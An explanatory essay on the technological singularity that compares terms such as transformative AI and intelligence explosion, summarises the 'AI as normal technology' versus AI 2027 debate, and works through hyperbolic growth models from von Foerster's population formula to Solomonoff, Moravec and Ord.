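|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology that improves faster and faster | Any single event, and any need for superhuman minds |
| Prediction horizon | The difficulty of foreseeing a world with smarter minds in it | The cause of the change and its speed |
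| Recursive self-improvement | The loop in which AI systems build better AI systems | The assumption that the loop speeds up instead of fizzling out |
| Intelligence explosion | The loop and its runaway speed | Any claim about the economy or daily life |
| Superintelligence | Machines far beyond the best human minds | How they came about, and how quickly |
| Transformative AI | An effect on the world as large as the industrial revolution | Any need for the AI to be superhuman or to improve itself |
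| Explosive growth | A rate of economic growth that people can measure | The cause of the growth, and everything that output leaves out |

Two suggestions from 1998 didn't catch on. More proposed "surge", which conveys rapid change without implying a break in history. Another participant, Peter McCluskey, proposed "the transcendence" or "the transcension", because neither suggests that anything becomes infinite. Vinge liked "the transcendence", but saw that its religious associations might make a comparison with religion harder to avoid.

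The narrower terms do leave out the idea that each change would lead to the next, from self-improving machines to superintelligence to explosive growth. That sequence may turn out to be real, but each step needs its own argument, and using a single word for the whole sequence makes the steps easy to miss. Unlike Kurzweil's definition, none of the terms in the table implies that anyone's life will improve.

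## Incremental and transformative change

Most technological improvements are small. An engineer makes an engine burn slightly less fuel, a programmer cuts a step out of a program, and over the years the gains add up. Much more rarely, people replace one way of producing or living with another, as when they gave up hunting and gathering for farming. Anyone who expects AI to make life a thousand times better within a few decades must expect this rarer kind of change, because ordinary improvement would take centuries to achieve as much.

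The economists Christopher Freeman and Carlota Perez published a widely used classification of innovations in 1988. Incremental innovations are the more or less continuous improvements that engineers, workers and customers make to existing things. Radical innovations are breaks, usually from deliberate research, that improving the older product could not have produced, as better coal-fired power stations could not have led to nuclear power. In a change of technological system, many related innovations and new ways of running firms affect several industries at once, as synthetic materials did in the twentieth century. The highest category covers the few changes, such as the spread of electricity, that altered how almost every industry worked.

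The distinction between incremental and transformative innovations is based on their novelty and reach, not on how much they improve anything. Many radical inventions never found a buyer, while the number of transistors on a chip has grown by about seven orders of magnitude since the early 1970s, largely through a long series of incremental innovations.

Economists also use the term "general-purpose technology". *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) takes its definition from the economist Richard Lipsey and his colleagues: a technology that starts with a lot of room for improvement and ends up with wide use, many different uses and many "spillover effects" on the rest of the economy. Steam engines, electricity and computers qualify. Nuclear weapons transformed war but don't qualify, because they have hardly any other use.

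### Size, speed and kind

People who call a change "transformative" may mean that it is very large, very fast, or alters how people live instead of helping them do the same things better. A change can have any one of these features without the others.

In the earlier example of an economy whose output per person grows by 2 percent a year, output reaches a thousandfold after about 350 years, but nobody would ever notice a break. Output per person would double over a 35-year career and grow about fivefold over an 80-year life. At 30 percent a year, it would grow almost 10,000-fold over the same career. The steady economy therefore passes the test of size but fails the test of speed. Speed matters more for people alive today, because they would not live to see more than the fivefold gain.

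Growth figures alone don't show whether people would live differently. Nobody can eat a thousand times as much bread, so most of the extra output would have to be things that don't exist yet, and life in 350 years would probably look very strange to us. But each generation would live only a little differently from its parents, so life can become unrecognisable through incremental change alone.

The industrial revolution, the standard example of transformative change, was slow by modern standards. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone date it in Britain from the mid-eighteenth to the mid-nineteenth century. It counts as transformative because it eventually changed so much and because the growth it started has continued ever since.

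### What "transformative AI" means

The usual definition of transformative AI comes from Holden Karnofsky, then at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that sets off a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger. He admitted that this left a lot to judgement, so he added a more detailed definition, which AI can meet in any of three ways:

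- It could do everything human scientists do, without their help, to develop some other technology that causes a transition of that size.
- It could do, without help and at about the cost of hiring people, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or earned more than half of the world's wages.
- A technology built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could itself be the main cause of such a transition.

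AI could be transformative without thinking like a person. Karnofsky gives the example of a system that reads the scientific literature, comes up with hypotheses and designs experiments to test them. It could speed up science as much as the Scientific Revolution did while being useless at most other things. This makes transformative AI easier to achieve than superintelligence.

Neither of his definitions specifies how fast the change must happen or requires it to be good. A government that used AI surveillance to make itself impossible to overthrow might meet the third condition. Even the agricultural revolution is an awkward model for the claim that AI will improve human life, since skeletons suggest that many early farmers were shorter and sicker than the hunter-gatherers before them.

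In a short note on the term, Open Philanthropy complained that most people who encountered the definition took it to mean something much smaller, the "4th industrial revolution" they had already heard about. To correct them, it compared six measures of human empowerment and wellbeing across recorded history. These measures changed much more after the first industrial revolution than after the Black Death, either world war, or the so-called second and third industrial revolutions.

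Open Philanthropy also distinguishes between when a transition becomes more or less inevitable and when people feel its effects. By 1810, the effects of the industrial revolution may have been practically guaranteed, although most were still to come. If the same is true of AI, a forecast that transformative AI will arrive in 2035 could be right even if daily life that year is much the same as it is now.

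Other writers use the word differently. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone collect four definitions, one of which covers only AI that "falls short of achieving superintelligence". They propose three tests. A change is practically irreversible if no group could undo it, however motivated, knowledgeable and well-resourced. It is broad if it affects most important parts of life, and extreme if it is very large by the standards of its time. Even a minor change can be practically irreversible. The QWERTY keyboard has survived since the 1870s because everyone has learned to type on it, although most people now think other layouts would be better.

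They then define three levels, each of which adds a test to the one before.

| Level | What the change must be | Past example | How AI might cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Practically irreversible, in one area of life | Nuclear weapons | Mass surveillance or swarms of armed drones |
| Transformative | Irreversible and broad, usually with a general rise in productivity | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Language models that people use in most kinds of work |
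| Radically transformative | Irreversible, broad and extreme enough to bend the long-run measures of human progress | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that together can do most economically useful tasks |

Karnofsky uses "transformative" for what Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call "radically transformative". Electricity, for example, is transformative in their sense but not in his. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also point out that no single technology has clearly caused a radical transformation, and that past ones came from clusters of technologies along with changes in society. They think AI could be an exception because it is more like a method for producing many inventions than a single invention.

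They chart the size of the industrial revolution using two measures, world output and war-making capacity. Both rose sharply, but a society can greatly increase its capacity for war without improving its people's lives.

### Electricity, the smartphone and smallpox

Before electricity, a typical factory had one large steam engine, which turned shafts and belts running through the building. Machines had to stand where the belts could reach them. When electric motors became available, many owners replaced the steam engine with a big motor but kept the shafts, the belts and the building, and they gained very little from the change.

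*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, puts the delay between Edison's first central generating station and a visible rise in productivity at nearly 40 years, relying heavily on the work of the economic historian Paul David. The gains came after owners completely redesigned their factories around the production line. They had to work out new layouts by trial and error, give workers more autonomy, and change how they hired and trained people.

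Electricity easily passes the tests of irreversibility and breadth, since switching it off now would kill huge numbers of people. It fails the test of speed. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think it also fails the test of extremity, because it didn't by itself change the trend in long-run measures of progress, as the industrial revolution did. Whether it changed how people worked depends on the year. In 1890 it was mostly a replacement for steam, but by the 1920s it had remade the factory. The later change came from people learning to use the technology as well as from improvements to it.

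The smartphone is almost the reverse. Within about a decade of the first iPhone in 2007, most adults in rich countries carried one, so it passes the test of speed. It also changed how people find their way, take photographs, meet partners and pass the time. Going back would be very hard now that banks and employers assume everyone has one. But as an invention it mostly combined existing devices, and productivity growth in rich countries was slow while it spread. Daily life changed without an obvious jump in its quality. Some of the smartphone's benefits may be missing from output figures because users don't pay for them, but few people would claim that it made their lives ten times better.

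Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century, and the last natural case was in 1977. Eradicating it was one of the best things anyone has ever done, but it meets few of the tests for transformative change. It wasn't broad, because it removed only one disease. It was slow, coming about 180 years after the first vaccine, though the final worldwide campaign took only about a decade. People who would have died lived the same kinds of lives as their neighbours. Eradication may even fail the strict test of irreversibility, because laboratories still hold the virus and a determined group could release it.

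Nuclear weapons clearly qualify as narrowly transformative, but it is harder to say whether the eradication of smallpox does. The definition therefore does not measure benefit.

### The case that AI is a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, with people adopting it as slowly as they adopted earlier general-purpose technologies and staying in control of it. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, so the term does not imply that AI is unimportant.

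They divide that process into stages. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns the methods into products. A person or firm then decides to use a product (adoption), and its use spreads through society (diffusion), sometimes with changes to firms, laws and customs. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives an example from programming. The language model is the invention, and a code editor built on it is the product. Early adopters use the editor to make their own simple apps. In the long run, people might adapt to having software made for each of them.

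Invention can be extremely fast, but Narayanan and Kapoor think each later stage has its own speed limits. Building a reliable product often requires real-world experience, which is slow and expensive to get. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but this took over two decades because mistakes on the road can kill people. Employees also know much that their organisation has never written down, so an AI system may have to learn it separately in each workplace.

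Hospitals, courts and insurers are even slower, because mistakes there are so serious. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. One reason for caution is a tool that Epic sold to hospitals to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting cases that doctors already suspected.

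Even where mistakes do little harm, people have to change their habits and firms have to reorganise, as the factory owners did. New scientific knowledge also often requires experiments on people, from drug trials to economic policies, and no society will let AI developers run these experiments as fast as they like.

They conclude from this that high scores on tests of AI ability don't show that large economic effects are near. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but lawyers spend very little of their time answering exam questions. They also doubt that AI will automate most of the economy all at once, because when a machine takes over a task, the task gets cheap and people move to work that machines can't do yet.

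Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI's effects will be slow even if its capabilities keep rising quickly, so the performance of a single model is not evidence for or against their view. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up from September 2025, they were puzzled that many readers came to agree with them after the disappointing release of OpenAI's GPT-5.

### The replies

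The main opposition came from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. That scenario, also published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research within a few years and then rapidly becoming superintelligent. The group's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* makes several objections, and the best is about who needs to adopt AI.

An intelligence explosion mainly requires the AI companies to adopt AI, and they are lightly regulated, expert in using it and keen to do so. Adoption by hospitals and courts hardly matters. If the companies' systems improve themselves while other organisations are still arranging to buy AI, much more capable machines will arrive before AI has spread far through ordinary adoption. The group expects those machines to help with the remaining obstacles, including the bureaucratic ones.

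The comparison with electricity has a weakness. The benefits of electricity were delayed for 40 years because people had to redesign factories to use it, whereas a sufficiently capable AI system could plan the redesign itself. It might still have to build several factories to find out which design works, and owners might be reluctant to scrap buildings they had paid for, but there is no reason to think the delay would again be 40 years.

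The AI Futures Project also objects to the argument from self-driving cars. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. Self-driving cars may therefore have taken long to train because current systems learn inefficiently, rather than because of a limit set by the world. The comparison overstates how quickly humans learn, since a teenager already has sixteen years of experience with moving objects. But once one copy of an AI system has learned something, all copies can have it. How much this helps depends on how much hospitals or law firms differ from one another.

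The two sides disagree even about how much AI is used now. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and argues that the most aggressive users set the pace. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that "deployment is not diffusion". They cite an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors used AI, but this included using it to type up dictated notes, and only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. They also report that almost a year after ChatGPT got its more powerful "thinking" models, fewer than 1 percent of its users used them on any given day. These figures are old now, but newer ones won't settle the dispute, because it is about what to count.

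A simpler complaint is that the name is wrong. According to the forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, Narayanan has described a future in which chief executives hand most of their big decisions to AI systems, which doesn't sound like a normal technology. He and Kapoor partly concede the point in the guide, saying that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, the historian Lee Vinsel (2026) makes the narrower claim that people are taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable", which could be true even if its later effects are not normal.

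### Where the two sides agree, and what they have revised

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in late 2025, is a joint statement by Narayanan, Kapoor and three *AI 2027* authors. It came out of a workshop where some of them spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none.

They agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning systems that learn, adapt, work independently and cooperate at least as well as the best humans, and can do virtually everything people do, but faster and cheaper. Until then, automating part of a job moves the bottleneck to some other part, so much depends on automating the last few percent. Suppose AI does 90 percent of a research project instantly and people do the remaining 10 percent at their usual speed. The project can go at most ten times faster. At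 99 percent the limit is a hundred times, and at 100 percent people no longer limit the speed.

They also agree that if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within a decade, the world would not be normal. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this will happen because they think no laboratory can build such a system without long practice in the real world. They accept that their view will have failed if it does happen. *AI 2027* considers this outcome more likely than not within ten years.

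Both sides have changed their views since April 2025. Between the publication of *AI 2027* and the Asterisk statement, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI moved from 2028 to 2030, Eli Lifland's from 2031 to 2035, and Thomas Larsen's from 2031 to 2033. They still expected the same sequence of events, but later.

Narayanan and Kapoor have narrowed their claim. In the original essay, they argued that AI's effects would be slow even if methods improved arbitrarily fast. In a footnote to the September guide, they admitted that they were more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. The following July, Narayanan (2026) made this exception part of the main claim in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a lecture to machine learning researchers in Seoul. He said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement.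 He still denied that any laboratory achievement could suddenly put everyone out of work.

This change is sensible, but it concedes a lot. Many people who believe in the Singularity could accept that AI will be normal until it starts improving itself. The remaining disagreement is about whether AI will improve itself, and how much the rest of the world would then slow it down.

The two sides also disagree less about the size of the change than their names suggest. In the joint statement, Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, as the industrial revolution automated most physical ones. If that happened, AI might well meet Karnofsky's condition about the jobs of 2016, and so count as transformative in his sense. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that people will by then be doing other jobs, many of them supervising AI. So a person can believe that AI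 is both a normal technology and a transformative one, provided the change takes long enough.

### Observations that would tell the two views apart

A year or two without major change would be weak evidence for either side, because both expected the world in early 2029 to look basically as it did in 2025, with people still doing most jobs.

High benchmark scores also do little to show which side is right, because both sides thought AI systems might match or beat human experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028. Embarrassing failures don't help much either, since neither side would have been very surprised if AI in 2029 still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris. Such failures would be more informative in the 2030s, because the *AI 2027* team expects them to disappear within about ten years, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to last much longer.

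Developments inside AI companies would be far more informative. If AI systems take over nearly all the work of AI research and progress speeds up only modestly, because experiments, computing power or real-world data hold it back, then Narayanan and Kapoor are right about bottlenecks. If progress becomes several times faster and stays that way, that would be strong evidence against their view. *At a glance*, the index of essays in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, includes one from August 2026 called "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research", a claim that later systems could overturn.

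Another useful indicator is how much practice a system needs in an unfamiliar workplace. Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits depend heavily on AI having to learn each industry's unwritten knowledge slowly and separately. A system that could join a company it had never seen and do a skilled job well within weeks, without special engineering, would remove one of the main reasons to expect decades of delay.

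The number of people outside the AI companies who have tried a product shows very little. It is more useful to know how many hours they use it, whether it replaces their work or only assists it, and whether anyone checks the result when a mistake could kill someone. If hospitals went from a new model to unsupervised treatment decisions in two years, and patients did well, such fast adoption would be hard to reconcile with the history of electricity. What happened to the people whose tasks AI took over would also matter. On the normal view, they move to tasks that humans still do better, but they would run out of such tasks if AI could do each new one as soon as people moved to it.

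Narayanan and Kapoor also made two predictions that others can test directly. They said AI would not meaningfully beat trained teams of people at forecasting political events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They discount persuasion experiments in which people give up only a small bonus to charity, since people often give to charity anyway. They admit it isn't clear how large a lead would count as meaningful, so the two sides would have to agree on that before looking at the results.

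## Singularities in the mathematical sense

Both sides of the debate over whether AI is a normal technology accept that AI could break the usual pattern if it starts to improve itself. Simple equations can describe this feedback. Some of them have a mathematical singularity, a date at which the growing quantity becomes infinite, while others produce enormous growth that always stays finite.

### The growth equation

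Let A be the size of whatever is growing, such as the speed of computers or the number of people, and let dA/dt be the rate at which it is rising at a given moment. Economists often use this equation:

dA/dt = kA<sup>r</sup>

The constant k only sets the pace of growth, while the exponent r determines how strongly growth depends on the current size of A. If r is 0, A rises by the same amount every year. If r is 1, doubling A doubles its yearly increase, so the percentage rate stays constant and growth is exponential. If r is 2, doubling A quadruples its yearly increase, so the percentage rate doubles. Any r above 1 gives hyperbolic growth.

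The table shows how long A takes to reach various sizes if it starts at 1 and k is 1.

| r | Time to reach 10 | Time to reach 1,000 | Time to reach a million | Time to reach infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (steady) | 9 | 999 | 999,999 | never |
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 61 | 1,998 | never |
| 1 (exponential) | 2.3 | 6.9 | 13.8 | never |
| 1.1 (hyperbolic) | 2.1 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 2 (hyperbolic) | 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.999999 | 1 |

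When r is 2, the solution is A = 1/(1 − t), where t is the time since the start. A is 10 at t = 0.9, 100 at t = 0.99 and 1,000 at t = 0.999. Each tenfold increase takes a tenth as long as the one before, so infinitely many of them fit into one unit of time. At t = 1 the formula divides by zero. At t = 2 it gives A = −1, but a number of people or the speed of a computer can't be negative.

With exponential growth, every tenfold increase takes the same 2.3 units of time, so infinitely many increases would take forever, and A is finite on every date. But exponential growth can be almost as fast as hyperbolic growth for a long time. A reaches 1,000 after 6.9 units of time if r is 1 and after 5.0 if r is 1.1, although only the second curve has a singularity.

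### The population forecast for 13 November 2026

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published an article in the journal *Science* that gave Friday, 13 November 2026 as the date of "doomsday", when the number of people on Earth would become infinite.

In most animal populations, crowding slows growth because more animals compete for the same food. The three researchers thought humans might be different. People communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at feeding and protecting itself, and might grow at a higher percentage rate as a result. They tested this idea on 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and the best fit was:

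N = 179 billion / T<sup>0.99</sup>

N is the number of people and T is the number of years until doomsday. Because the exponent is close to 1, the population roughly doubles each time the remaining time halves. In the growth equation, r is about 2.01.

The formula typically differed from the estimates by about 7 percent. The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, calls it a "surprisingly accurate model" of population history. The exact day was much less certain, since the researchers' margin of error was five and a half years either way.

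Here are the formula's values for the middle of three later years:

| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | just over 4 billion |
| 2000 | 7.0 billion | just over 6 billion |
| 2025 | 131 billion | 8.2 billion |

The first two actual figures follow from milestones on the reference website FindEasy, which lists a population of 4 billion in 1974 and 6 billion in 1999. The third comes from StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026), which uses United Nations data.

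The formula's predictions were too low at first. In 1987, Stuart Umpleby of George Washington University published a follow-up in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". According to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), the formula was more accurate in the 1970s and 1980s than many demographers' projections, and the actual population began to fall below its predictions in about 1993. Willms, however, puts the population still slightly above the prediction in 1994.

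After that, the formula's predictions quickly rose above the actual population. For 12 November 2026, the day before doomsday, it gives about 60 trillion people, with roughly two square metres of land each. The researchers had foreseen this crowding. They expected technology to keep producing enough food, so our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death".

The fit failed because it required the annual population growth rate to keep rising, from 1.5 percent in 1960 to 3.8 percent in 2000 and 72 percent by the middle of 2025. The real rate peaked in the early 1960s, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen points out in UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026). It had fallen to about 1.2 percent in the early 2000s and 0.8 percent in 2025, according to DataReportal's *Digital 2026* (2025).

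Von Foerster and his co-authors calculated that halving the birth rate would stop population growth, and they imagined a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", that would hold the population steady. Fertility has since fallen to slightly less than half its 1960 level without such a mechanism. The United Nations (2024) expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slightly.

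*End of the world in 2026?*, a post on a physics blog, criticizes the formula for ignoring finite resources. Shortages would have stopped the growth eventually, but birth rates fell first, and they were already low in rich countries where food was plentiful. The post argues more convincingly that a good fit to the past does little to show when the curve will reach infinity, because a curve with a slightly different exponent and a doomsday around 2100 also fits reasonably well.

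Even if birth rates had stayed high, the formula would have failed, because by mid-2025 it required the population to double in about eight months, which is less time than a pregnancy takes. It also fails for the distant past, since it puts one person on Earth about 200 billion years ago, before the universe existed.

### Computers that speed up their own improvement

A similar feedback could occur in computing. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years while people do the research, and then AI systems take over, running on the computers they are improving. Their first doubling takes two years. They now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on:

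2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After four years, the computers have doubled in speed infinitely many times. At each doubling, their speed is 4/(4 − t) times what it was at the start, so this is again hyperbolic growth with r = 2.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) credits this model to an article by Ray Solomonoff, who attended AI's founding workshop in 1956. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) calls the idea "Solomonoff's law" but takes the shrinking series from something Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Solomonoff's article doesn't contain the series, although his model works on the same principle.

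The four-year result depends on several assumptions:

- AI systems do all the research from the start.
- Each doubling takes the same amount of research as the one before.
- Researchers who think twice as fast finish in half the time, so they never have to wait for an experiment or a factory.
- Every improvement reaches the researchers' own computers immediately, and money never runs short.
- Computers can go on getting faster without limit.

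Changing the second assumption has a large effect. If each doubling takes one and a half times as much research as the last, the doublings take 2 years, 1.5 years, 1.125 years and so on, and the singularity comes after eight years instead of four. If each takes twice as much as the last, the extra work cancels the extra speed, so every doubling takes two years and there is no singularity. Ord points out that Moore's law has needed more and more labour and money to keep going.

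The fourth assumption becomes absurd in the later doublings. The tenth, which makes the computers about a thousand times faster than at the start, takes about 34 hours. In that time, somebody would have to design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips.

The version that Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, actually published includes money. He lets c be the combined size of the human and artificial computer science community, with the human community counting as 1. People spend money on computers that do research, which raises c. A larger community makes computing cheaper more quickly, and cheaper computing means that the same money buys more artificial researchers. He combines these steps in one equation:

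dc/dt = 0.173(c² − 1)/2 + R

The constant 0.173 makes the cost of computing halve every four years when c is 1, and every two years when c is 2. Four years was Solomonoff's estimate of the halving time when he was writing. R is the rate of spending, scaled so that when R is 1, one year's spending at the initial prices buys as much research capacity as the whole human community has.

Because of the c² term, c becomes infinite at a finite date for any positive R. Solomonoff gives the time as 4.62 years if R is 1, 11.11 years if it is 0.1, and 21.51 years if it is 0.01. Solving the equation exactly gives about a tenth of a year less in each case. A hundredfold cut in spending therefore delays the singularity by about 17 years.

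Solomonoff did not believe the infinite value. He wrote that such infinities usually indicate that the equations no longer hold, and that the critical assumption was that computing would keep getting cheaper. He still thought the research community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years of his middle case. He compared this to getting a century of inventions, from aeroplanes to lasers and computers, in a single year. He called the effect "future shock" and was unsure whether people would use the inventions wisely.

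The roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) simplified the model further in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. He assumed that each new unit of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers by a fixed factor. If people add knowledge at a steady pace, the speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers produce all the knowledge, at a rate proportional to their own speed, then their speed grows as 1/(1 − t) and becomes infinite at t = 1.

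### Why the length of each round matters

These equations mostly treat improvement as continuous, as if each small advance in an AI system took effect almost as soon as somebody thought of it. In practice, improvement comes in rounds. Researchers, human or artificial, design a new system, train it or build the chips for it, and only then use it to help develop the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the "generation time", a term he borrows from the study of populations, diseases and nuclear chain reactions.

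He proves that growth in rounds becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold. All the rounds together must take a finite amount of time, and their improvements must add up to an infinite total. He names the first condition after Zeno, the Greek philosopher who puzzled over how a runner can finish a race made of infinitely many ever-shorter stretches.

The proof has three cases. If the lengths of the rounds add up to an infinite total, only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so A is still finite on that date. If the improvements add up to a finite total, A never passes that total. If the lengths have a finite total and the improvements have an infinite one, infinitely many rounds finish by some date, and together they take A past every finite number.

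Infinitely many rounds can fit into a finite time only if their lengths shrink quickly enough. If the rounds last 1 year, then ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, their lengths approach zero, but the total still grows without limit, although it takes 12,367 rounds to pass 10 years. If each round instead lasts half as long as the one before, starting at 1 year, the total never exceeds 2 years.

The amount of improvement in each round hardly affects whether there is a singularity. Ord compares two cases. In the first, the rounds last 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, and there is no singularity even though each round multiplies A by 2<sup>A</sup>. In the second, the nth round lasts 1/n<sup>1.01</sup>, which is very slightly less, and there is a singularity even though the nth round adds only 1/n to A.

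Whether growth has a singularity may be a poor guide to the size of the change. If A starts at 1, both cases complete four rounds in just over two years. By then, A is about 3 in the case with the singularity and has more than 600 digits in the case without one. The singularity comes after about 100.6 years, and about seven months before it, A is still only about 500.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines might take decades, and developing a better way to train a model might take months. An AI system can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but he expects such improvements to run out quickly if nothing else changes. Whether real AI research could satisfy his conditions is partly an empirical question, but any fixed minimum generation time, even one second,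 rules out a singularity.

Growth can still be faster than exponential. Suppose A starts at 1 and each round takes a year and adds A² to it. The yearly values are 2, 6, 42, 1,806, about 3.3 million and about 10 trillion. The continuous version of this rule is the growth equation with r = 2, which reaches infinity after one year. With yearly rounds, A is only 2 at that point, and although its number of digits then roughly doubles every year, it never becomes infinite.

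Ord calls this double-exponential growth, and it can occur in continuous models too. His example is dA/dt = A log A. If A starts at 10, it reaches 100, then 10,000, then 100 million, at equal intervals. The number of zeros doubles in each interval, whereas exponential growth would add the same number of zeros each time. This might happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each learned a little from all the others, so that each one's output rose with the logarithm of the number of researchers.

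Ord discovered that Kurzweil had already suggested the same equation for the same reason in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec. Kurzweil preferred it because it has no singularity, and said that it was hard to explain how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. According to *singularity as phase transition* (2011), he derives formulas that allow hyperbolic growth in the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, then dismisses them on similar grounds. Kurzweil, the Singularity's best-known advocate, therefore doesn't expect a singularity in the mathematical sense. He says in the book that growth rates "will still be finite" but so extreme that they will seem to rupture history, and he estimates a limit of about 10<sup>90</sup> calculations per second for the whole universe.

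Ord's result also makes growth figures harder to interpret. Suppose some measure of AI rose by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after. If the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points, the measure would grow faster than exponentially but never become infinite, although people might conclude from the first three months that it was heading for a singularity. Without strong assumptions about the growth equation, no finite stretch of data can show whether a singularity is coming, because that depends on everything that happens afterwards.

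### How far growth gets before the formula fails

Ord is not sure that anybody who works on these models believes in the infinite values. Hutter thinks the laws of physics will probably prevent a singularity in the strict sense. But he says present computers are so far from the physical limits that turning the whole planet into the best possible computer would reasonably approximate a singularity. If a model has a singularity, some factor the model leaves out must become dominant before the date of the singularity. The useful question is how many orders of magnitude A rises before that happens.

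Whether advanced AI improves human life by many orders of magnitude may depend very little on whether the growth curve has a singularity. Suppose the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long, until doublings reach some minimum time. The curve then has no singularity, but if the minimum is short enough, it still rises by many orders of magnitude in little more than four years.

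| Shortest possible doubling | Singularity? | Years to a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | yes, after 4 years | 4.0 |
| 1 month | no | 4.3 |
| 6 months | no | 7 |
| 1 year | no | 11 |
| 2 years (no speed-up) | no | 20 |

A minimum doubling time of one month removes the singularity but delays the thousandfold increase by less than four months, while a minimum of one year delays it by seven years. The length of the minimum therefore matters far more to how different the world will be in a decade than whether there is a singularity.

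A ceiling on A also matters. Ord expects an intelligence explosion to go through several phases. Growth starts at the exponential rate that human researchers can sustain, then speeds up as AI systems shorten the rounds. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential, and finally it levels off. The limits of physics might set the final level, but so might those of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data. Growth could fit a hyperbola perfectly on the way up and still level off after a thirtyfold increase, far short of a thousandfold one.

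A hyperbola can fit data over a long period without covering many orders of magnitude. Von Foerster's formula for world population rises from about 95 million people in AD 1 to 5.6 billion in 1993, when the real population started to fall behind the formula. That is growth by a factor of about 60, or less than two orders of magnitude, in nearly two thousand years. A hyperbola that described AI for only five years might cover far more growth.

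The number of orders of magnitude also depends on what A measures. In Moravec's model, computer speed and knowledge become infinite on the same date, but by the time speed has risen a thousandfold, knowledge has risen by only 6.9 units. People working at their old steady pace would have added that much in 6.9 units of time.

Some measures can become infinite without anything very strange happening. Engineers often measure how long a machine runs, on average, before it fails. If the machine became perfectly reliable, this measure would be infinite, but the machine's success rate would only rise to 100 percent. A system that fails one task in 100,000 completes about a thousand times as many tasks per failure as a system that fails one in 100, but its success rate is 99.999 percent rather than 99 percent.

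Ord gives the same warning about the best-known measure of AI progress, the length of task that AI systems can complete about half the time, which the research group METR tracks. If that length became infinite, AI systems would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work in METR's tests, but they might still be unable to learn from experience as people do or to think of anything original.

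## Whether AI that improves AI leads to an intelligence explosion

The growth formulas show how fast computers would improve if they sped up their own development, but not that AI research works that way. In 2010 Chalmers set out the argument that it does, one premise at a time, which makes it easy to see where the argument could fail.

### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

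1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", that is, if no war, ban or lack of interest stops people or machines from building what they can. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument allows a much slower transition than Kurzweil expects.

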